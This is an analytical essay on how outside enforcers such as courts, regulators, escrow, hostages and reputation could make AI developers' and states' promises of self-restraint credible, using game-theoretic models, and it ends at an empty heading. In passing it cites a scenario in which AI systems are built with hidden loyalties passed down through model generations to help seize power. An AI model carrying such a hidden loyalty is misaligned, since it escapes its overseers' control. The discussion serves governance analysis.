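# External enforcers that make promises of self-restraint credible

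## Why a promise of self-restraint needs someone to enforce it

A promise of self-restraint is a powerful party's promise not to use its power in some way that would benefit itself but harm others. Kings have made such promises to their creditors, governments to rival governments, and companies to the public. The subject matters more now because some companies and governments expect artificial intelligence to give whoever leads in it far more power than anyone holds today. Economists, lawyers and political theorists have long studied what makes such promises believable, and much of their answer concerns outside parties who can stop or penalize a breach.

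In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, proposed a related promise called the Windfall Clause, under which firms would commit in advance to donate a meaningful part of their profits if AI brought them a historically unprecedented windfall.

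Even if everyone who wrote the Charter meant it, that only shows what they intended in 2018. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the two texts and found nothing in the new one about stepping aside. The new statement does contain a weaker, related idea. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. He also promises openness about when, how and why the principles change, which commits the company to announcing a change but not to avoiding one.

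Anthropic, a rival developer, has a similar history. Its original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework, and dropped the pledge to pause. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Nobody need have lied in either case. The promise had become burdensome to keep, and the party that would bear the burden could also rewrite the promise.

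### What makes a promise credible

The promisor is the company or state that promises to restrain itself. An enforcer is an outside party that can penalize the promisor for breaking its promise or prevent it from doing so. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because keeping it will still be the promisor's best or only option when the time comes.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It first defines a credible pledge loosely, as one that adversaries believe, then adds that in game theory they believe it because keeping it would be rational at the relevant moment. Being believed is not enough, because a good liar can meet the looser standard. The paper points out that a state that means to dominate its rivals has even more reason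 than a peaceful one to offer reassurance, since doing so gives it time. Rivals therefore learn little from the words alone. They also have to allow for new leaders, or for current leaders whose aims change once domination comes within reach.

A promisor may want someone to have power over it because a promise nobody believes does it no good. If rivals fear that American AI will destroy them, they may attack before it arrives, and the United States would suffer badly in that war even if it won. Patell and Guest add that reassurance need not be perfect. Rivals may already doubt that such powerful AI is possible, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would abuse it, so a modest gain in confidence, which even an imperfect enforcer could provide, might be enough to prevent an attack.

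### Checks inside and enforcers outside

Promisors usually offer internal checks, such as a board of directors, a safety officer, a published policy, or staff who are free to object. These checks catch mistakes and slow down hasty decisions, but they do much less to restrain a promisor that has changed its mind, because the promisor may be able to replace them. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within five days he was set to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

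Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, bases part of its advice on this difference. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the path to power, but argues that no leader can unilaterally remove government oversight. It also gives a reason to expect internal checks to weaken. The possibility that subordinates will refuse an order is probably the oldest internal check. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse, but AI workers loyal to one person would end that dependence.

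Whether a body counts as external depends on who is promising. A federal court is external to a software company, but much less so to the government that appoints its judges and carries out the court's orders.

### Six ways to enforce a promise

Courts can order a promisor to pay damages or stop breaking its promise, and can punish disobedience with fines or prison. They need a claimant with standing (the legal right to bring that claim), evidence of the breach, and officials willing to carry out the judgment.

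Charity regulators supervise organisations that hold assets for a charitable purpose. Depending on the jurisdiction, they can block a sale of those assets or act against the trustees. Their authority covers only charities, so it doesn't extend to most technology companies. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, is an exception.

The attorney general of a US state is its chief law officer, and in many states both regulates charities and enforces consumer law. An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf where no private person has standing, and can obtain money or binding conditions in a settlement. Enforcement then depends heavily on one official's priorities, budget and access to the company's records.

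In escrow, a third party holds an asset and returns or forfeits it under agreed conditions. Patell and Guest imagine the United States depositing resources that it would lose by breaking a commitment to restraint and recover by honouring it, though they concede that this is well outside the usual range of policy. The holder needs reliable information about whether the promisor has broken the commitment, and enough physical or legal control to stop the promisor from taking the asset back.

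A hostage is something the promisor values, places in another party's power, and loses if it breaks its promise. Rulers once handed over their sons. In economics, the hostage is usually an asset, such as a factory on the partner's territory. The arrangement depends on the other party having physical control of the hostage, and on the promisor valuing the hostage more than whatever it would gain by breaking the promise.

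When a promise is backed by reputation, a promisor who breaks it loses future dealings, as customers, investors or allies turn elsewhere, but nothing they already have. In politics, the penalty that voters or other states impose on a leader who breaks a public commitment is called an audience cost. Enforcement through reputation doesn't require legal authority or anyone to hold assets as security, but it does require that people hear of the breach and that the promisor still needs them afterwards.

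### Whether anyone could outgrow every enforcer

Each of these arrangements works only if the promisor cannot overpower whoever operates it. Decisive AI capability is AI strong enough for its holder to overpower any party that might try to enforce a promise against it. Writers on international security speak of a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, and experts are divided on the question.

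If AI systems can do the work of engineers, including those who build AI, a small lead might compound into a large one and then into weapons that rivals cannot counter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that a lead of mere months could be decisive and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

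Nuclear weapons are the hard case, because a state that can still retaliate after absorbing an attack is a crude but formidable enforcer. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how AI might disarm such a state. An attacker would have to destroy the silos, find every submarine and mobile launcher, and shoot down whatever survived. Pimpale thinks expense, not physics, has prevented this. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, so that a leading state could afford both radar satellites that spot submarines' wakes and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his example, shooting down a $1 million missile with a $10 million interceptor costs the defender more than the attacker, but an interceptor price of $100,000 would reverse that.

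The arithmetic is less convincing than the mechanism. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, and a tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. Pimpale also draws on the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. Eliminating all of that would cut costs by a factor of two or three, so the rest of the saving has to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale reasonably points out that a device satellites use to measure their orientation can sell for over $100,000 and may contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components, with testing and design making up most of the difference. The tenfold figure depends heavily on how far that example generalises.

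Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that a first strike on a rival's nuclear submarines would be risky even with advanced AI. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat could lose everything, and nobody can rehearse such an attack. Rivals would also jam sensors and plant decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the analyst Edward Geist's view that AI may help the side that hides more than the side that seeks. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that a technological lead brings political dominance. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union, and it lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan to opponents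 with far weaker technology. Their main exception is a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in weeks or months and rivals have no time to adapt.

A long lead also might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage is less likely than those who want to race suppose, because present security cannot stop states from stealing models, and a state facing subjugation may turn to sabotage or even missile strikes. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to fear near-total loss of power if America alone had superintelligence, but it still locates the danger in the gap between rivals rather than in any fixed threshold. Evidence from real deployments cannot yet settle much. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) judges it too early for an empirical assessment even of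 the narrower military uses he considers, and he leaves out AGI.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Both make the outcome depend on how large the lead grows and how quickly rivals respond, and neither has shown whether a large lead and a slow response will occur together. But even if the sceptics are right about deterrence, it mostly protects states with nuclear weapons and does nothing for a state attorney general, a company's customers or a government's own citizens. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A promisor could become too powerful for the parties meant to hold it to its word (the power shift problem) well before it could dominate the world.

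### Firms and states

A state can tax a firm, fine it, jail its executives or refuse to do business with it. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, as Desmarais recounts. Even if the order was wrong, it shows the government's power over the company.

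A state has no superior that can make it keep its promises. No police force can arrest it, and its own courts rely on it to obey their rulings. Enforcement falls to other states, which can retaliate or withdraw cooperation, and to the state's own institutions and citizens. A promise that a court could easily enforce against a company may therefore have no obvious enforcer when a government makes it.

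In practice, the line between AI companies and governments is less clear. Governments buy AI from companies, and the Pentagon has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Patell and Guest add that the two may grow closer, and that foreign governments may see them as a single actor, as when Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American state power. A company might also escape its government's control. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive has each generation of AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next, until the army deploys them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments in an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

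### Four questions for any enforcer

An enforcement arrangement can fail at several points, and strength at one does not make up for failure at another.

1. Can the enforcer detect a breach? Satellites and missile defences are hard to hide, but Winter-Levy warns that a leap in how well a state's AI reads intelligence it already collects might go unnoticed. Patell and Guest stress how hard it is to verify that no secret AI system exists.
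2. Will the enforcer act? An official may have other priorities, and a trading partner may prefer to keep trading. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it.
3. Is the penalty large enough? It has to outweigh what the promisor would gain by the breach, at the time of the breach.
4. Can the promisor defeat or seize the enforcer? It might ignore a judgment, take back the deposit by force, or get its own people appointed to the regulator.

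OpenAI's 2018 clause does badly on all four counts. Outsiders could see whether the company went on competing, but could hardly judge whether a rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. The Charter gave no outside party the job of acting on a breach. It also set no penalty, so a breach risked only damage to OpenAI's reputation and whatever consequences charity law might add. OpenAI did not have to overcome anyone's opposition to leave the clause out of its next statement of principles.

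## Theory: how hostages, escrow and reputation make promises credible

OpenAI remained entirely free to drop its 2018 clause, which made the clause weak. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained how people can gain by giving up such freedom. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer just says that $16,000 is his limit, he won't be believed, because the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose he makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

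Promises work in a similar way, except that the other side welcomes the restriction. Schelling points out that textbooks list a "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Few people would lend to a company they could not sue. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim would inform on him. The victim would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling suggests that the victim do something in front of the kidnapper that the kidnapper could later use to blackmail him. Giving the kidnapper this power helps the victim because it makes his promise credible.

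The two sides also need something they can observe. An employer who can't see how hard a salesman tries pays him by the sale, so the salesman earns less when he is unlucky as well as when he is lazy. Removing the temptation is sometimes easier. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless for that purpose.

### Hostages in trade

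Oliver Williamson applied the idea to ordinary commerce in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), which reworks his 1983 article. In his example, a supplier has to buy equipment that is useful for only one customer. The supplier pays for it after the customer places an order but before the customer decides whether to take delivery. If demand is weak, the customer cancels and the supplier is left with equipment it can't resell.

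In a numerical illustration of his model, the equipment costs 15 and making the goods costs another 20. The goods' value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without protection, the supplier has to charge 50. At that price the customer takes delivery only half the time, so the supplier needs a margin of 30 on each delivery to recover its 15 on average. If the customer posts a hostage worth 15, which goes to the supplier if the customer cancels, the supplier can lower its price to 35, because it recovers its 15 whether or not the customer cancels. The customer then takes delivery whenever the goods are worth more than 20, which is 80% of the time, and its expected gain rises from 12.5 to 17. The supplier breaks even in both cases, so the customer gets the whole benefit of the hostage it posted.

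In this calculation, the best hostage is worth as much to the supplier as to the customer. Cash fits that description, but Williamson has doubts about it because the holder may want to keep it. A supplier could provoke the customer into cancelling by withholding information or doing the bare minimum. It could also falsely claim to have bought equipment, then use a technicality to keep the bond. When the hostage only has to show that the customer is a good risk, Williamson prefers something the holder has no use for. He gives the example of a king who must hand over one of two daughters he loves equally, and says the king should send the ugly one because her captor is less likely to want to keep her.

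*The Hostage Problem*, by the economist David Friedman, gives a plainer example. If a buyer leaves a deposit on a shipment of rice, the seller has a reason to keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. Leaving his eldest son instead removes that temptation while still giving the buyer a great deal to lose by backing out. So a good hostage is worth more to its giver than to its holder, at least when the giver can't be sure of the holder. But such a hostage does little to make up the other side's losses after a breach. The national deposit that Patell and Guest imagine would involve the same tradeoff, since the holder might want to keep resources valuable enough to compensate rivals.

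### The trust game

Social scientists study the general problem with a small model called the trust game. The sociologist Werner Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, sets out how it runs. One party first decides whether to rely on a promisor. If it does, the promisor decides whether to keep its word. These payoffs are illustrative but satisfy his conditions:

| Outcome | Relying party | Promisor |
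|---|---|---|
| Nobody relies on the promise | 0 | 0 |
| Promise relied on and kept | 50 | 50 |
| Promise relied on and broken | −50 | 150 |

If the other party relies on the promise, the promisor gets 50 by keeping it and 150 by breaking it, so the promisor will break it. The other party foresees this and doesn't rely on the promise. Both end up with 0, although each would have had 50 if the promise had been believable.

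Raub then adds an opening move in which the promisor may post a hostage. The promisor loses the hostage only if the other party relies on the promise and the promisor then breaks it. The gain from breach, G, is 150 − 50 = 100 in the table. If the loss is certain, the promisor does better by keeping its promise whenever the hostage is worth more than 100 to it. The other party can foresee this, so it relies on the promise.

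In practice the loss is rarely certain. Let H be what the forfeit is worth to the promisor, and p the probability that an enforcer actually imposes it after a breach. A promisor that cares only about average outcomes will keep its promise if

pH ≥ G.

If G = 100 and p = 0.5, a hostage worth 150 produces an expected loss of only 75, so the promise fails. The promise holds with a hostage worth 220, which produces an expected loss of 110. The threshold is 200, twice the gain from breach. The probability p falls quickly when enforcement requires several steps to succeed. If outsiders have an 80% chance of detecting the breach, and the enforcer then has an 80% chance of acting and, if it acts, an 80% chance of collecting, p is only about 0.51.

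A holder can misjudge H badly. Friedman tells of John Marshal, a minor baron in England's 12th-century civil war, who gave his son William to King Stephen as a guarantee that he would surrender a castle if no help arrived within three days. John used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the means to make more sons. Stephen had overestimated H, and his reluctance to kill a child he had come to like reduced p to zero.

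An enforcer can also punish a promisor that has kept its word, because of an accident or a misleading measure such as the salesman's sales. If this happens with probability q, an honest promisor expects to lose qH, and a breach adds only (p − q)H to that loss. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the hostage worth 220 deters a breach only up to a gain of 88, so it is no longer enough and the promisor would have to post 250.

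### When a hostage is worth posting

A promisor may prefer not to post a hostage large enough to keep it honest. Raub (2004) built a fuller model in which a hostage can bind the promisor by making breach less attractive, compensate the other party for a bad outcome, and signal something about the promisor that outsiders can't observe.

Raub's later survey illustrates these with an employer deciding whether to train an employee who might then leave for a better job. The employee can sign a contract to repay some of the training costs if he quits early, which binds him and compensates the employer. Or he can buy a house near the office. The employer gets nothing from the house if he leaves, but leaving would now mean moving again. The purchase is also some evidence that he doesn't expect an offer from another city, since buying would be more costly for him if he did.

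The hostage has to be large relative to G to bind the promisor. Compensation becomes essential when a bad outcome is likely even if the promisor behaves well, because a guarantee of good behaviour then doesn't protect the other party enough.

The promisor compares what it gains by being trusted with the cost of the arrangement, which includes legal fees, the lost use of the asset and the risk of losing it undeservedly. In the table, an honest promisor gains 50 by being trusted. A hostage of 250 with q = 0.1 means an expected accidental loss of 25, which leaves at most 25 to cover the other costs. Raub finds that this risk limits how valuable a hostage can be before the promisor refuses to post it.

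When breaches are hard to detect, that limit can prevent a larger H from making up for a low p. If p is 0.2 and q is still 0.1, H has to be 1,000, and an honest promisor would expect to lose 100 in order to gain 50, so it would do better not to make the promise. Better monitoring, which raises p and lowers q, is then worth more than a larger deposit.

In Raub's model, even a promisor that is capable of cheating may post a large hostage, win the other party's trust, and then keep its word because the hostage binds it. Posting a hostage signals that a promisor is reliable only if the arrangement costs reliable promisors less to set up. For a long-lived promise, binding seems to me more valuable than signalling, because a signal concerns the people in charge today, while a hostage can also restrain their successors if those successors value it as much.

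### Reputation as a bond

A promisor with nothing to deposit may still have future business to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that is enough to make a firm deliver quality that its customers can't check before they buy. They assumed that no court would enforce the promise, but that every customer would learn of any cheating, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. Even then, a firm that sells at the ordinary competitive price will cheat, because competition has pushed its price down to its costs and it gives up no extra profit by losing future sales. To give the firm something to lose, customers have to keep paying more than it costs to produce the promised quality, a premium that Klein and Leffler compare to protection money.

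The size of this bond depends on how much the promisor cares about the future. Let π be what it earns in each period from being trusted, over and above what it could earn otherwise. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. It is less than 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the relationship might end. Breaking the promise brings in G now and costs π in every later period. Those losses are worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). The promise holds if

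δπ/(1 − δ) ≥ G.

Whether the promise holds is very sensitive to δ. With π = 10 and G = 100, it fails at δ = 0.9, where the future income is worth 90, and holds at δ = 0.95, where that income is worth 190. If a promisor with δ = 0.95 learns that its business has a 6% chance of ending in each period, its δ falls to about 0.89 and the future income is worth only about 83. The promise then fails, although the promisor is just as patient and earns as much per period as before.

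A known end date is even worse. In the last period there are no future sales to lose, so the firm cheats and customers refuse to pay the premium. That leaves the firm nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that reputation can survive if customers know the firm will close someday but don't know when. A promisor that expects to stop needing other people by a particular date is in a similar position to a firm with a known closing date, which is one reason growth in its power matters so much.

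These profits attract competitors. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms compete for them by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works as collateral. Customers who don't know what a product costs to make can still see that the firm has a lot to lose.

Schelling also suggests dividing a promise into steps, so that a modest reputation is enough to make it credible. If two people each agree to send $1 million to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, whoever pays second may be tempted to cheat. If they alternate small payments, neither ever risks more than one of them. Someone with a reputation worth 90 would gain by sacrificing it for 100, but would lose by sacrificing it for 10. Splitting the temptation of 100 into ten separate temptations of 10 therefore removes the incentive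 to cheat, provided the promisor can't take all ten at once.

Hostages and reputation can also reinforce each other. In the examples above, neither the hostage of 150, with an expected loss of 75, nor the reputation worth 90 could deter a breach worth 100. If the promisor loses its reputation even when nobody collects the hostage, the two together raise the expected loss to 165, which is enough to deter the breach.

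### What a third party adds

In a large market, a cheat can move on to someone who hasn't heard about him. Milgrom, North and Weingast studied how a judge without police might help in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), a paper inspired by medieval merchants. In their basic game, two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. They prove that honesty can last even if the same two traders rarely meet, because a cheat's next partner can punish him. This requires everyone to know everyone's record, and the discount factor δ to be at least as large as both β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β). If α = 2 and β = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4, so a δ of 0.6 is enough.

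Traders don't each need to know everyone's record, because they can pay the judge to tell them about a new partner's. Only those who have asked can bring him a dispute, which gives traders a selfish reason to stay informed and gives the judge an income. A trader who ignores a judgment against him risks losing later partners, so the judge can get his rulings obeyed without seizing anything. The system works only if the costs of asking, giving evidence and hearing cases are low relative to the profits from trade.

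Medieval merchants probably did not rely on such a system. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015) reports that the Champagne fairs, the paper's main example, had no private judges and depended on public institutions, including a dedicated public court. The model is still a useful account of how a judge can support reputation, but the fairs are poor evidence that private judges can replace a state.

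An escrow agent prevents the other party from keeping the deposit by inventing a breach, but both sides then depend on the agent.

### Why the enforcer needs its own reason to be honest

Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), began with the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that hiring guards would help a husband who distrusted his wife, since he couldn't trust the guards either. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson 2009) reviews Hurwicz's general theory, which treats enforcement as part of a larger game where the enforcer is another player with its own temptations.

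The reputation inequality also applies to an escrow agent. Suppose the agent holds 220 in cash and earns a fee of 10 per period for as long as people trust it. At δ = 0.95, its future fees are worth 190. A promisor that would gain 100 from a breach can't profitably offer the agent a bribe of more than 100, so the agent would refuse. But the agent could also keep the 220 for itself, which is more than its future fees are worth. A deposit large enough to deter the promisor from a breach may therefore also be large enough to tempt the agent to steal it. If the promisor expects the agent to keep the money whatever happens, p and q are both 1, (p − q)H is zero, and the deposit gives the promisor no reason to keep its word.

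Schelling saw that in his own example the seller of the house could bribe the third party with a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet. His remedy was an institution that takes on many such contracts and depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. An agent with twenty clients like the one above has future fees worth 3,800, so no single client's bribe of 100 will tempt it. But it also holds 4,400 in deposits, and having more clients does not stop it from stealing them all at once. Using a hostage that is worthless to the agent would remove that danger, but would leave nothing to compensate the victim.

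Enforcers can also extort money from people who have done nothing wrong. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to damage honest traders' reputations unless they pay him. They find that their system can survive some such threats, but they don't try to cover every form of bribery and extortion.

Even an enforcer that isn't greedy may fail to act if it gains nothing by punishing a breach. Stephen had nothing to gain by killing William once John had broken his word. If the forfeit goes to the victim, the victim has a reason to insist on it, but also a reason to allege breaches that never happened. It therefore helps if the party that decides whether a breach has occurred neither holds the deposit nor stands to receive it. This separation achieves little if the promisor can choose the decision-maker or control its budget, because the promisor can then get a favourable ruling without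 paying a bribe.

Adding a guardian to watch each guardian leaves the new guardians unwatched. Enforcers can instead watch one another, if each has something to lose by tolerating another's misconduct. According to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, Hurwicz's theories also included "intervenors", ethical people who can change the outcome. Such people may well matter, but to make a promise credible, the promisor's rivals would have to know who they are and expect them to stay in their posts.

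*Commitment, Coercion and Markets* argues that markets need both institutions that enforce contracts and institutions that stop people with coercive power from abusing others' property rights. An enforcer strong enough to collect from a powerful promisor also has coercive power, so the promisor will hesitate to hand over a valuable hostage unless something restrains the enforcer too.

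## Theory: what happens when the promisor becomes stronger than the enforcer

A promise holds when the expected penalty for breaking it, pH, is at least as large as the gain from breaking it, G. Here H is the value to the promisor of the hostage it has posted, and p is the probability that the enforcer will collect it. If G is 100, H is 150 and p is 0.8, the expected penalty is 120, so the promisor keeps its word. As the promisor grows stronger, it has more to gain by breaking the promise, and the enforcer finds it harder to collect. If G rises to 1,000 and p falls to 0.2, the expected penalty from the same hostage is only 30. For the promise to hold, the hostage would have to be worth 5,000, more than thirty times its original value.

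The promisor also has to post the hostage early, while someone can still make it do so, but at that point it may not own anything worth 5,000. It could pledge a share of its future wealth, but that pledge is another promise that someone would have to enforce when p is 0.2. And as Patell and Guest point out, if AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum that looks very large today may later look trivial to the country that pledged it.

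### Why a coming shift in power can start a war

Rivals can foresee the promisor's growth in power and may act before it happens. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains how such an expected shift can cause a war even when both sides are fully informed about each other. War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off than fighting. Parties to a contract dispute can avoid the expense of a trial through binding arbitration, but states often have nobody to enforce an arbitrator's decision.

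In Powell's model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, and either can fight for all of it. Suppose war would permanently destroy a fifth of the benefit, and the discount factor δ is 0.95, which makes the whole stream worth 20. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 70% chance from the next period on. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 11.2. If it waits, it can get at most the entire benefit for one period and 0.44 per period after that, because the rising state could then expect 0.56 per period from fighting and won't accept less. Waiting is therefore worth at most 9.36, so the declining state attacks.

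The rising state would like to prevent this. War gives it only 4.8, so it would be better off letting its rival have 12 of the 20. But even if it gave up the whole benefit in the first period, it would have to accept about 0.42 per period afterwards, when it could get 0.56 by force. The declining state can do this calculation too, so it doesn't believe the offer, however sincere.

The size of the shift matters. For very patient states, war is certain if

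Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the jump in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. Here 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 50%, waiting would be worth 12.4 and the declining state would keep the peace.

The speed of the shift also matters. If the rising state's chance of winning rose from 30% to 70% by one percentage point per period, the two states could adjust the division as they went along, and the rising state would never have to promise more than it would later want to give. A lead in AI is therefore more dangerous if it opens up over months than over decades.

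Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, so the problem isn't limited to states. He also argues that better information doesn't always help. In his reading, Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted. A promisor that opens its files to outsiders may convince them that it currently means well, but this doesn't limit what it will be able to take later.

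Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace* that this explanation is incomplete because it doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. That seems right, and it matters for AI. In the example above, a war settles the division for good. But attacking a rival's data centres might only delay the rival if it could rebuild them, so the declining state would gain less than the example suggests.

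The commitment problem may also persist after power has shifted. Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that an already dominant state has difficulty committing not to exploit its economic position, so weaker states may choose war even if they are rising.

### A game of restraint

Patell and Guest adapt this line of work to AI. In their game, State A is about to gain decisive AI capability and State B is afraid of it. Only A knows whether it is restrained, meaning that it would gain nothing by dominating B, or aggressive.

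The game has three stages. First, A chooses a penalty m, such as damage to its reputation, that it will suffer if it dominates B. Next, B sees the penalty and decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If B doesn't start a war, A gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to dominate B. An aggressive A gains V_D from dominating B, and B loses V_B, which is larger than c.

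| Outcome | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| B starts a preventive war | −c | −c |
| A dominates B | V_D − m if aggressive, −m if restrained | −V_B |
| A holds back | 0 | 0 |

At the last stage, an aggressive A gets V_D − m from dominating B and 0 from holding back, so it holds back only if the penalty m is at least V_D. If the penalty is that large, A posts it whether it is restrained or aggressive, neither kind of A dominates B, and B has no reason to attack. If V_D is 1,000, for example, the penalty must be at least 1,000. Patell and Guest also assume that A is certain to suffer the penalty. If the probability were only 0.2, the penalty would have to be at least 5,000.

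B can't even use a smaller penalty to tell which kind of state it faces, because an aggressive A will copy whatever a restrained A does. If the aggressive A refused to post the penalty, B would attack and A would lose 50. If it posts the penalty, B leaves it alone, and A can later dominate or hold back, whichever is better for it, so it ends up with at least 0.

Posner and Vermeule's *The Credible Executive* (2007) describes the same difficulty inside a country. A president with bad motives can say the same things as a well-meaning one, so voters may withhold powers that they would like a well-meaning president to have.

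Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive A might fear leaving its advantage unused, because B could then develop powerful AI of its own. If A fears this more than a war now, and m is at least V_D + c, A will refuse to post the penalty and so reveal that it is aggressive. This does little to keep the peace, because B then attacks and the result is war. It also takes a penalty of at least 1,050 in the example, while 1,000 is enough to restrain an aggressive A that doesn't have this fear.

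### Why spending money is not enough

State A could instead show that it is serious by incurring a sunk cost, which is money spent up front that it cannot recover. This does not bind A, because the money is gone whether or not A later dominates B, and so does not affect that decision.

Sunk costs don't reveal A's intentions either. A restrained A would pay up to 50 to avoid a war in which it would lose 50. An aggressive A would pay up to 1,050, because peace also preserves its chance to dominate B. An aggressive A will therefore make any payment that a restrained A would make. Spreading the payments over many years doesn't help if A owes them regardless of what it does.

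Patell and Guest give the example of a government that devotes researchers' time to making AI systems follow their written rules. Developers and governments want such systems anyway, so this spending is weak evidence of restraint. Patell and Guest still see an indirect benefit from sunk costs, because voters may resent a broken promise more if the country has already spent a lot of money on it.

A recoverable deposit works differently, because A loses it by dominating B, so it can restrain an aggressive state. Like the penalty in the basic game, it must be worth at least V_D. But the asset has already left A's hands, so the penalty doesn't depend on voters caring about a promise to a foreign adversary or on other states still having leverage over A. A deposit can therefore raise p, but it doesn't reduce G.

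Posting a deposit can leave A worse off if it doesn't reassure B, because in this version of the game A also loses the deposit if B attacks. Patell and Guest's equations leave out mistaken forfeits. If an honest A had a one in ten chance of wrongly losing a deposit of 1,000, its expected loss would be 100, twice the cost of the war, so it would rather post no deposit and risk an attack by B.

### Uncertain rivals and changing leaders

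So far B has been certain that A will gain a decisive advantage, but real rivals may be much less sure. With the same numbers, B will wait as long as it thinks the chance of domination is no more than c/V_B, or 10%. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A will gain the advantage, and a 50% chance that A would then use it. The chance of domination is then 20%, so B attacks. If a penalty reduces the 50% to 20%, the chance of domination falls to 8% and B waits.

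A penalty well below 1,000 could have that effect if B doesn't know how much A stands to gain. A penalty of 400 would stop a government that would gain 300 by dominating B, though not one that would gain 1,000. The promise also may not have to last forever, because if B expects to catch up, it only needs A to hold back until then.

This reassurance may weaken as AI improves and the situation the promise was made for gets closer, because it depends on B doubting that A will gain the advantage. If B comes to think that A is 90% likely to gain it, the combined chance is 18% even with the penalty in place, and B attacks.

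B also has to consider that A's intentions or leaders may change after A makes the promise, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. If the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is greater than c/V_B, B attacks even if it fully trusts A's present leaders. That limit is 10% in the example, but it would be 1% if B's loss from domination were 5,000 instead of 500. A 1% limit would be very hard to meet for a country that elects a president every four years. Patell and Guest add that rivals may assume the worst, because no official has ever held as much power as decisive AI capability would bring.

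This calculation assumes that a government that turns aggressive will dominate B. But if the penalty is at least as large as V_D, even an aggressive government holds back, and a change of leaders makes no difference. The type shift problem is therefore largely that a penalty chosen for today's leaders may be too small to deter their successors. A penalty large enough to deter the most tempted successor would deter both, provided the successors care about the loss.

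### Enforcement without a stronger enforcer

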